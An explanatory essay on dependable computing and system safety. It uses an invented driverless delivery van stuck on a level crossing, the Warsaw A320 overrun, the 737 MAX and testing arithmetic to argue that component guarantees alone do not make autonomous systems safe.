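# Can a larger human and technical system make a failing autonomous component safe?

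## What does it mean for a system to tolerate a failing component?

Dependable computing is the branch of engineering that builds trustworthy systems out of parts that sometimes fail. Its central idea dates back to at least 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, advised that the surest check on a calculation was to give it to "separate and independent computers" (human calculators), and that the check was stronger if they used different methods. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces the idea from Lardner to the first electronic machines of the late 1940s and 1950s. The parts in those machines were so unreliable that engineers duplicated them and compared the results, or tripled them and took a vote.

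Engineers now apply the same approach to autonomous components, which are parts of a system that select their own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driving software, a drone's flight controller, and a program that reads and answers a company's mail. Such a component will sometimes go wrong however carefully its makers build it. What happens next depends on everything around it, including other machines, a remote operator, a passer-by, a fire brigade and a rule book. Whether those surroundings can make up for the failure is partly a question of engineering and partly a question of who bears the consequences. Discussing either question usefully requires agreed terms for what went wrong.

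### Fault, error, failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out the standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A system's service is its behaviour as perceived by its users, who may be people or other machines. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

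Suppose a programmer types a plus sign where a minus belongs. This fault can lie dormant for years, until some input makes the program run that line. The fault then becomes active and puts a wrong number into memory, which is the error. Many errors end without further effect because the program overwrites the wrong number before using it. If the number reaches a screen or a motor, the program has failed.

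Randell (2008), in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, treats a fault as a cause, an error as a state and a failure as an event, and cares more about keeping these distinct than about what they are called. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international software standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, which roughly swaps the meanings of "fault" and "error".

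The chain continues past the first failure because every component is itself a system inside a larger one. When an error reaches the edge of a component, the component fails, and that failure is a fault for the system that contains it. One component's failure can also be a fault for a neighbouring component. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the scheme to AI agents that call outside software tools: a tool server that returns an error message or a garbled answer has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent.

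In an invented case, a company runs forty small driverless delivery vans from one control room. One van, with nobody aboard, is on its way into a town when it loses its position estimate halfway over a level crossing on a single-track railway.

The trouble starts with a defect in the satellite receiver's software, which does not reject signals that have bounced off large metal surfaces. The defect lies dormant until a row of tank wagons stands in the siding next to the crossing. Reflected signals then put wrong distances into the receiver's memory (the error), and the receiver reports a position nine metres from the true one (the failure).

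For the van, that report is a fault. The van's software compares it with the position implied by the cameras and wheel sensors, detects a mismatch, and marks the position estimate as invalid. The van now has no usable position, which is the error at this level. The planning software cannot compute a path without one, so it commands a stop, and the van comes to rest across the rails. The van's failure is that it no longer carries parcels.

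For the company, one stationary van is a fault in a fleet of forty. The dispatch system lists it as "paused", the same label it gives to a van waiting at a kerb. This misleading record is the error. If nobody in the control room checks, the company fails to do what others depend on it to do, which is to keep its vans off the track or telephone the railway when one gets stuck there.

That failure reaches the town, meaning its roads, railway and emergency services, from outside. The error is now in the signaller's view of the line, which shows the crossing as clear. This may lead to a collision, or someone at the roadside may call the number on the crossing sign, in which case the signaller holds the train for twenty minutes and an ambulance takes a longer route.

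At each level, the failure could have been kept from spreading to the next. Randell points out that a component's failure need not be a fault for the surrounding system, depending on how that system relies on the component. If the van's designers had let it drive the next ten metres using only cameras and wheel sensors, the receiver's failure would not have spread beyond the van.

### Breaking the chain

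Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. This usually takes two steps, detecting the error and then recovering from it. The system can recover by returning to a saved earlier state (rollback), moving to a new state without the error (rollforward), or using spare information to work out the right value (compensation). A system that compensates all the time, such as three computers that vote on the output, masks its faults. One of the three can then fail unnoticed because the output still looks correct, and if a second fails, no majority remains. No fault-tolerance mechanism is perfect, and engineers use the word coverage for the probability that a mechanism catches a failure in time, given that the failure has occurred.

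Rollback works better for computation than for traffic. A program can reload yesterday's file, but the van on the rails can't return to an earlier state. Recovering it means moving it somewhere new while trains are running.

In this vocabulary, a technician's repair does not count as fault tolerance, because the technician comes from outside the system. But Avižienis and colleagues add that if one defines a larger system that includes both the machine and its repairers, the same repair is fault tolerance within that system. This is why it makes sense to ask whether a town can tolerate a failing van, and why the answer depends on what one counts as part of the system.

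### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the terms between

Engineers classify designs by what still works after a fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) collected the definitions car engineers used and found that they conflicted. Some writers called a system fail-operational if it kept its full function after a fault, while others used the term if it kept just enough function to come to a stop.

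Their own taxonomy is based on the safe state, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". For a combination of faults *f*, the operability *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it stays in a safe state without providing that function, and −1 otherwise. If the system still provides that function, its label also depends on how the performance still available, *p*ₐ(*f*), compares with the nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ that a fault-free system should reach. The table illustrates each case with the delivery van.

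| Regime | Operability | Performance | The van after losing its satellite position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1 | *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | A second receiver takes over and the trip goes on as before |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1 | *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ | The van goes on at walking pace, using its cameras |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | no function left | The van stops in an empty lay-by |
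| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | does not matter | The van stops on the rails |

A label such as "fail-operational" describes how a system responds to a particular combination of faults, and it applies only loosely to the system as a whole. A van can be fail-operational when it loses one receiver and fail-unsafe when it loses a receiver and a camera. Twenty distinct faults give more than a million combinations, and a single uncovered one can make a claim about the whole system false. Car engineers regularly assume that faults occur one at a time, and their labels hold under that assumption.

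The label also depends on which level of the system it describes. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system in which two electric motors push the same rack. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism forces it to apply no torque. Motor A no longer does its job, but it fails harmlessly, so it is fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the steering needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational for that fault. If motor B can supply only part of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

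Here the larger system does better than its part, but in the level crossing example it does worse. Suppose the manufacturer requires the van to brake to a standstill and alert the control room if it loses track of its position. By that requirement, the van stopped on the rails belongs in the third row of the table, but anyone in the approaching train would put it in the fourth. Stolte and colleagues allow for this when they insist that nobody can judge whether a state is safe without considering the neighbouring systems. For the same reason, they treat the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped condition that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue, as only potentially safe.

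The railway air brake is the classic fail-safe device. Compressed air in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes released. If a hose bursts or a coupling separates, the air escapes and the brakes go on. Engineers admire the design because nothing has to detect the fault or choose a response. But a stopped train is safe partly because signals keep the next train away from it. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different way to tolerate failures.

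Two other common terms are fail-silent and graceful degradation. A fail-silent component is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, limited to producing no output. This is useful when a duplicate is ready to take over, because the failed component doesn't send wrong values that conflict with the duplicate's. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out, partly because other writers don't clearly distinguish it from fail-safe, and partly because silence also conveys information when a component is supposed to send output continuously. Graceful degradation is a broader, looser term for giving up some functions or performance after a fault while keeping the essential ones. The nearest exact term is fail-degraded, and the standard example is a combustion engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. For an automated vehicle, the taxonomy includes the number of trips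 it can still offer as part of its performance, so a van that can deliver only on its own side of the railway would also be fail-degraded.

### Safety is not reliability

Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service, reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. People confuse the three in ordinary speech, and this confusion is harmful when they are discussing driverless machines.

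A system can be safe, available or reliable without being all three. A van that never leaves the depot is safe but useless. A van that stops fifty times a day for ten seconds each time loses a little over eight minutes, so it is available more than 99 per cent of the time. It is still very unreliable, and whether it is safe depends on where it stops. A van that never interrupts a trip, because its software carries on with the last position it received, may have an excellent reliability record until it crashes.

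The attributes can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as one example. A fail-safe stop gives up availability to gain safety. On an empty test track this inconveniences only the operator, but on a public road it also delays other people. Switching a system off can also reduce safety because, as Sommerville (2011) observes in *System Dependability*, a system that is down may be failing to carry out essential safety checks.

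### When people belong to the system

A socio-technical system consists of machines together with the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure they depend on to operate. Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, in *Introduction: Dependability and Responsibility in Context*, define it more narrowly as a group of people working with complex technology towards a common purpose. The wider definition fits the level crossing better, because the ambulance crew has to cope with the parcel company's van without sharing the company's purpose.

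When a system includes people, three things that the vocabulary had taken as given become uncertain. One is the system's boundary. A circuit board has an obvious boundary, but somebody has to choose an organisation's, and the choice decides which failures anyone prepares for. Shaw's *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes how a flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike brought down 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's first analysis, it had validated its last code release months earlier and had released only data the night before. The company had left data outside the boundary of what it needed to check. It found the flaw within hours, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand, and the disruption lasted for days.

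The parcel company can draw the system's boundary around the van and conclude that everything worked, but a boundary around the town gives a different result. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure one system's trust in another by how far the first lacks the means to tolerate the second's failures. They add that such trust is "perhaps unthinking or unwilling". In this sense, a town with no plan for a van on the rails trusts the parcel company, whether or not anybody there agreed to it.

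People also disagree about whether a failure has happened. Randell therefore adds a "judgemental system", separate from the system and its environment, that decides what counts as failure. It might be a detector circuit, a person holding the specification, or a court of enquiry years later, and different judges may reach different verdicts. Dobson and colleagues go further and say that failure in human affairs is a judgement, not a behaviour. That seems too strong for a collision, which any competent judge would call a failure. It is about right for the twenty-minute delay, where the company's log shows a correct emergency stop and the railway's log shows an obstruction of the line.

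The parties also disagree about causes. One can always ask what caused a fault, and Avižienis, Laprie and Randell remark that the concept of a fault serves to stop this search for earlier causes. Where the search stops depends on who is looking. The receiver's engineer would name the missing signal filter, while the railway would more likely name the decision to route vans over the crossing. In everyday English, "fault" also means blame, and whoever causes an accident is not always to blame for it. In an example from Dobson and colleagues, a train driver passes a red signal and causes an accident, but the blame may lie with the operating company that failed to train him.

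The specification, the statement of correct service used to judge whether a system has failed, is the hardest of the three. Under the 2004 vocabulary, a system can comply with its specification and still fail because the specification described the job badly. Shaw retells a case that Nancy Leveson described some forty years ago, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor and its rule for any fault was to "leave all controlled variables as they were". A fault occurred when the computer had just opened the catalyst valve. The engineers had meant the rule to apply to temperature and pressure, but the programmers had applied it to the valve setting, so the valve stayed where it was and the reactor overheated. "On loss of position, brake to a standstill" is a rule of the same kind.

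Sometimes a service works well because people work around a clear written rule. Dobson and colleagues describe a cancer clinic where consultants often forgot to order the drugs for a patient's chemotherapy. The day before each session, a nurse checked for the order. If it was missing, she placed an unsigned one with the pharmacy, which later swapped it for a signed prescription. The rules didn't allow her to do this, so a secure computer system that enforced them would have removed the clinic's fault tolerance.

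Sommerville accepts that a definitive specification is possible for control systems and for work governed by detailed procedures, such as air traffic management, but he thinks it is practically impossible where many groups with conflicting needs use one system. The van stands where a railway, which is governed by such procedures, meets a town street, which is not.

### Why learned components make this worse

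Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from examples, so there is usually no specification for its central task. Engineers turned to learning because nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what a van looks like in rain. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) studies a simulated car that follows the vehicle ahead by camera, using two widely known image-recognition networks. In one simulated scene, the software fails to detect a vehicle. According to the paper, the networks "do not have error specifications", meaning that nobody has stated how wrong their output may be, or when.

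This undermines the first step of the fault-error-failure chain. The taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues assumes a sufficient specification and faults that can be listed separately, though they wonder whether such a list is practicable for complex systems. A network can overlook a vehicle without a loose wire or a coding error. Calling the training data or the design the fault doesn't give an engineer a list of conditions to prepare for. Shaw adds that because such software is statistical, any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic, and that much of what experts know about a task is missing from the records the software learns from. The knowledge that is recorded is scattered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations among the sources of safety requirements,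 and proposes that AI models draft formal requirements from them for people to review, which may help where the knowledge has been written down.

A partial solution is to specify how the whole system should behave, without specifying the component. In the car-following study, the requirement concerns the car's behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance, and can be stated without defining what a vehicle looks like. How well this approach works depends on the application. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, place AI systems on a scale. At one end are self-driving cars, where conventional engineering surrounds the learned parts and can check them from outside. At the other are general-purpose agents that do whatever a person at a computer might do, for which they write that it is "not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it".

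The delivery van is one of the easier cases. The requirement "No van may stand on the rails" is short and exact, and it applies however the van senses its surroundings. But a device that enforces it has to determine where the van is, and in the example the van's positioning has just failed.

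## Why is a guarantee about one component not enough?

A better satellite receiver would not be enough to make the van on the rails safe. Its maker could filter out reflected signals, test the receiver for thousands of hours and certify that the reported position is never more than two metres wrong. That certificate would be worth having, but the dispatch screen would still show a stranded van and a parked one under the same label, and nobody would yet have the job of telephoning the railway. Leveson, an MIT engineer who had worked on software safety for thirty years, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that, in general, guarantees about parts do not guarantee the safety of the whole.

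### Leveson's argument

Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when no part fails. Like Avižienis and colleagues, she distinguishes reliability from safety. She measures reliability against a part's specified requirements, so failure is always relative to a requirement. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody concludes that the brakes failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

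Her next premise is that a part's requirements can call for behaviour that does harm in the larger system. When the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the probe had landed, so their program shut down the engines, and the probe fell to the surface. The legs and the software had both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and the overheated reactor in Shaw's retelling is another of her examples.

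Leveson also argues that a system can be safe even if its parts are unreliable. Fail-safe designs are one example. Human operators are sometimes another, because they can prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that would have caused it, which Leveson counts as unreliable behaviour. Even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, can make its product without interruption while poisoning the neighbourhood. Greater reliability can even reduce safety, since a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts. Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and that engineers have to control safety at the system level.

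To write the right requirement for the lander's engine software, somebody had to know what the legs do when they unfold, and no amount of work on the software alone would have revealed that. The software can still be called a faulty part because its requirements were wrong, and Avižienis and colleagues count a bad specification as a fault. But this part of Leveson's argument holds whatever one means by "failure".

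Leveson's argument is less clear-cut when she extends it to organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Different people had designed the ship, the berth and the timetable, and Leveson writes that each decided sensibly on the information they had. The berth was too low for the ship, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to bring the bow down. To keep to schedule, the first officer left the car deck before anyone had closed the doors. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed. But the crew member responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin, which is a component failure in any ordinary sense. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. The case therefore supports a weaker claim than the Mars lander does,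 namely that decisions made far away from a failure can affect whether it is harmless or fatal.

### Benchmarks and alignment

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to machine learning in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two classes. Results on a benchmark (a standard test set) describe the model, as do measures of its robustness to disturbed inputs and of its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as people want. Kroll and colleagues accept that responsible design needs such properties, but deny that these properties establish safety, because safety also depends on what the model is used for and on the people, incentives and machinery around it.

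Kroll and colleagues argue that using one very large model for a whole task leaves fewer separate parts but does not remove the interactions, because the model itself combines many components, inputs and human choices. They think developers also overlook interactions when they add a filter or a second model to screen the first one's output and then treat the product as safe.

One of their cases shows that a model can score well and still cause harm. A model used in US healthcare selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced this error. The developers missed the problem even though they had worried about bias.

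Most of their evidence comes from famous disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. These cases can prove that sound parts are not enough, but they can't show how much of the total harm comes from interactions and how much from bad parts, because they were chosen for having ended badly.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The aircraft's braking logic had worked as designed, and Poland's Main Commission for Aircraft Accident Investigation found that the aircraft was serviceable in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

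An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. The reversers direct engine thrust forwards. The spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the A320's designers made both depend on evidence that the aircraft had landed. The spoilers extended only if the shock absorber on each main landing gear was compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required both shock absorbers to be compressed. The crew could not override either condition.

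The pilots had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. A storm front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted to blow from behind the plane. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The control tower was working from delayed wind data. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

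The spoilers and reversers began to work only when the left shock absorber compressed. Until then, the wings were carrying too much of the aircraft's weight for it to compress, and the spoilers, which would have removed that lift, could not open. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more, on a runway so wet that the tyres slid on the water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. The commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop.

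The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had overlooked the tailwind on their own display, and they could still have broken off the landing. The commission listed the design of the braking logic, and a manual that gave no landing distances for the higher speed, as contributing factors. If the pilots count as parts of the system, then not every part did its job at Warsaw. But the accident does show that a safety device can help cause an accident on the ground by meeting its own guarantee, which here was never to open the spoilers in the air.

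The commission also recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. That recommendation matters because what investigators call a cause affects what gets repaired. Leveson describes a fault in the flight computers of an older Airbus, the A300, that had contributed to several incidents. Nobody had formally called the fault a cause, so the modification to fix it was recommended instead of mandatory. China Airlines delayed the modification, and 264 people died when one of its A300s crashed at Nagoya in 1994.

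### The 737 MAX

A guarantee can also rest on an assumption about people. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS that moved the tail's stabilizer to bring the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, the left sensor gave a falsely high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

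In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard beforehand. Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and brings less demanding design requirements. This classification rested on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with federal guidance.

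Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but its engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. In the real aircraft, the same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in flight therefore had to notice several problems at once, rather than the single one tested in the simulator.

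Three crews met the fault in service, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew in the same aircraft used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric stabilizer controls, turned them back on, saw the problem return, and turned them off again. They trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The next day, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered more than twenty nose-down movements in six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cut-out switches when the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cut-out position shortly before the crash.

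Unlike the Mars lander, both aircraft had a part that failed, the sensor. MCAS itself responded to the false reading as designed. The mistake in the safety assessment was to conclude that the hazard was not severe because the pilots could correct it. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing had cited to regulators the good record of a similar subsystem in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the airline pilots.

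### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists track such conditions with a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract consisting of an assumption *A* about its environment and a guarantee *G* about its own behaviour. The engineer proves that if *A* holds, then *G* holds. If *A* is false, the proof is still correct, but *G* may not hold.

To use the guarantee, someone therefore has to show that the rest of the system keeps *A* true. Suppose a device in the delivery van guarantees that the van never stops on the rails, assuming that its position is correct to within two metres. The receiver has to supply that accuracy, and its own contract may assume that no large metal surface is nearby. Tank wagons parked in the siding would break that assumption, and only the railway knows when they will be there. The chain of contracts now depends on a company that has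 never heard of the device, and it holds only if someone arranges for the railway to pass on this information or keeps the vans away from that crossing.

The contracts must also not depend on each other in a circle. If two vans face each other across a narrow bridge, and each is guaranteed to cross provided the other crosses first, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, identified two weaknesses in proofs about software. The first is that people and tools make mistakes in proofs. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem, and machine checking has since done so. The deeper weakness is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the world. A bridge builder allows for this uncertainty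 by adding extra steel, but software usually has no equivalent because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable load.

Assumptions about people are the hardest to write down. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed methods for assessing the risk of AI-enabled systems and found no risk equation with a term for how well the AI, its operators and their organisation fit together. They propose adjusting the usual risk estimate by a factor between 0 and 2. The factor is low where staff are trained and understand the system's limits, and high where, for example, managers put speed before safety. If the estimate is simply multiplied by this factor, even the worst-run organisation can only double it. That seems much too little for a case like the 737 MAX, where a mistaken belief about pilots put a fatal hazard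 in the wrong class.

### What testing can show

Without a proof, one can run the component for a long time and count its failures. Even if there are none, the length of the run limits how reliable one can conclude the component is.

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*λn*). The 95 per cent upper bound on *λ* is the rate at which a failure-free run of *n* hours would have a 5 per cent chance. Setting *e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λ* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the strongest claim the tester can make with 95 per cent confidence is that the rate is below one per thousand hours. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

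| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running non-stop | 10,000 units running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure per million hours | 3 million | about 342 years | about 12.5 days |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion | about 342,000 years | about 34 years |

The billion-hour figure is the usual requirement for catastrophic failure conditions in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini show that it is not excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. They also reach much the same limit by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a product run for *t*₀ hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another *t*₀ hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours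 therefore require either observing a billion such hours first or starting with a strong, well-founded belief that the product is that reliable.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait for a first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000. Their figures are higher than those in the table because their target is ten times stricter and they calculated a different quantity, but the practical conclusion is the same.

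A large fleet can reach the million-hour target for many purposes, but the hours count only if they resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Every change to the software also raises doubts about the earlier hours, because a repair can introduce a new fault. This matters because many faults rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

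A team's good record with earlier products gives less assurance about its next one than we might expect. If the team has met its target in all of *n* previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of missing the target. Regulators have had to accept similar uncertainty. According to *Design for Validation*, the British aviation authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software of the A320, which it had nevertheless certified. The paper recommends designing systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

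### The case for better components

An engineer might fairly object that all this can sound like a reason to neglect components. A driverless car that overlooks fewer pedestrians will hit fewer of them. The engineer could add that most identifiable improvements in safety came from better brakes, tyres and engines, and that saying "safety is a system property" gives a manufacturer an excuse to ship a poor product and leave its customers to make it safe.

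A simple model shows how far this is true. Let *λ* be the number of times a component fails per hour, *u* the share of those failures that the surrounding system does not prevent from causing harm, and *i* the hourly rate of accidents that arise from interactions without any failure of the component. The total accident rate is *λu* + *i*. If, for illustration, the component fails once per thousand hours, one in a hundred of those failures does harm, and there is one interaction accident per million hours, the total is 11 accidents per million hours. Making the component ten times more reliable reduces the total to 2, which removes most of the harm. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 1.1, because nearly all the remaining accidents come from interactions that no improvement to the component would prevent.

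So the objection is right about immature components but weakens as they improve. Leveson grants that preventing component failures worked in the simpler electromechanical systems of the past. She holds that interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, but we cannot tell from cases like hers how large *i* is for a particular driverless car or software agent. The model also holds *u* fixed, although it may rise as *λ* falls, because people who rarely see a failure get little practice in dealing with one.

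The worry about excuses is justified, and it applies to both providers and customers. Kroll and colleagues describe AI providers who disclaim whatever happens after delivery, and organisations that put a nurse in charge of checking a chatbot and then blame her for the error she missed. A customer can just as easily cite the provider's benchmark scores and skip its own checks. The claim that safety belongs to the whole system supports none of these excuses, because it makes each party responsible for more.

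Leveson writes that high reliability is not necessary for safety, while Kroll and colleagues call the checking of components a necessary precondition for assessing a system. Both can be right, because how reliable a component needs to be depends on how well the rest of the system can handle its failures. The delivery van can manage with a mediocre satellite receiver if it can use its cameras to creep off the crossing, but it needs good brakes because nothing else will stop it in time. By the same reasoning, the alignment of an AI model matters most where no person or mechanism could contain the consequences of its errors. Kroll and colleagues reject the study of disasters from hypothetical future AI, but their argument about components doesn't support that rejection.

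A reliable component also makes the surrounding system's job feasible. If each of the forty vans loses its position once in a hundred hours, the control room gets a call every two and a half hours on average. If each loses it once in ten hours, a call comes every fifteen minutes, and the staff start to miss some. This assumes that the vans fail independently, unlike the many driverless cars that stopped at once during a blackout in San Francisco.

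Proofs add what testing cannot, even when they cover only part of a component's behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini note that proving a property, such as the absence of deadlock, makes everything else easier to assess. A contract that states its assumptions is even more useful, because it lists conditions for people to check when they build a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. For the van's receiver, one condition would be "no large metal surface near the crossing". Somebody can ask the railway about the wagons every morning, or fit the van with a device that detects when its satellite position and wheel sensors disagree and acts before the van reaches the rails.

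## Can a simpler mechanism catch the failure in time?

A device that stops the van short of the rails when its satellite position and wheel sensors disagree would be much simpler than the software that drives the van, because it would not need to recognise pedestrians or plan a route. It would still have to detect that something is wrong, take control from the driving software, and bring the van to a state where it does no harm, all before the van reaches the track.

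Suppose the van travels at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If detection takes half a second and switching takes a tenth of a second, the van covers 4.8 metres before the brakes go on. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which here is 8 metres. The device can therefore help only if the receiver fails at least 12.8 metres before the rails. If it fails 10 metres before them, the van stops on the track even though all three steps work as designed.

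Cutting detection time to a tenth of a second would reduce the distance needed to 9.6 metres. But the device would then have to act on one or two readings instead of waiting for several to confirm the mismatch, so it would make more unnecessary stops. Some kinds of recovery are too slow to work in so little time. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues note in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* that rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state, takes time and computing resources and is poorly suited to hard deadlines, even inside a computer.

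### Missing outputs and plausible ones

A component that stops working altogether is easy to catch. Engineers use a watchdog timer, which the component must reset at regular intervals. If the component crashes or hangs, the timer runs out and triggers an alarm. The timer works without any information about what the component does.

Hardware faults that corrupt a calculation are harder to catch, but duplication works well against them. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) describes "lock-step" designs, in which two identical processors run the same software and one checks the other at every clock cycle. This check detects a random fault in one processor but not a mistake in the software, because both processors then produce the same wrong result.

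Engineers can also check whether a value is reasonable. A van cannot move nine metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a position reading that jumps that far must be wrong. Lussier and colleagues describe a related device called a safety bag, which intercepts a component's requests and rejects any that break fixed rules. Their laboratory in Toulouse put such a checker between the planning software and the hardware of several robots, including a museum tour guide called Rackham.

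Plausible wrong outputs get past all of these checks. If the reported position drifts nine metres along the road over half a minute, every reading still arrives on time, in the right format and close to the one before. An image-recognition network that misses a pedestrian still produces a well-formed list of objects. A diagnostic model that misses a tumour reports "no abnormality", which is the correct answer for most patients. To catch such errors, the monitor needs other information about the world, and somebody has to decide in advance what that information should be.

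Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a safety-case template that divides the monitor around a machine-learning component into three guards, for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. On the van, these could check for thick fog, a camera that has stopped sending images and a planned path that mounts the kerb. None would detect a pedestrian the component had missed in clear weather.

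### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that the monitor catches in time, so a late detection counts as a miss. Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous failures, *c* the coverage and *s* the probability that the fallback succeeds once called. The rate of unhandled failures is *λ*(1 − *cs*). With one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, coverage of 0.99 and a fallback success probability of 0.95, this rate is 0.001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 6 per 100,000 hours.

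| Coverage | Fallback success | Unhandled failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the fallback accounts for five sixths of the unhandled failures, so an engineer should work on that. Even a perfect fallback would leave one unhandled failure per 100,000 hours, because some failures aren't detected in time for better brakes or backup software to help.

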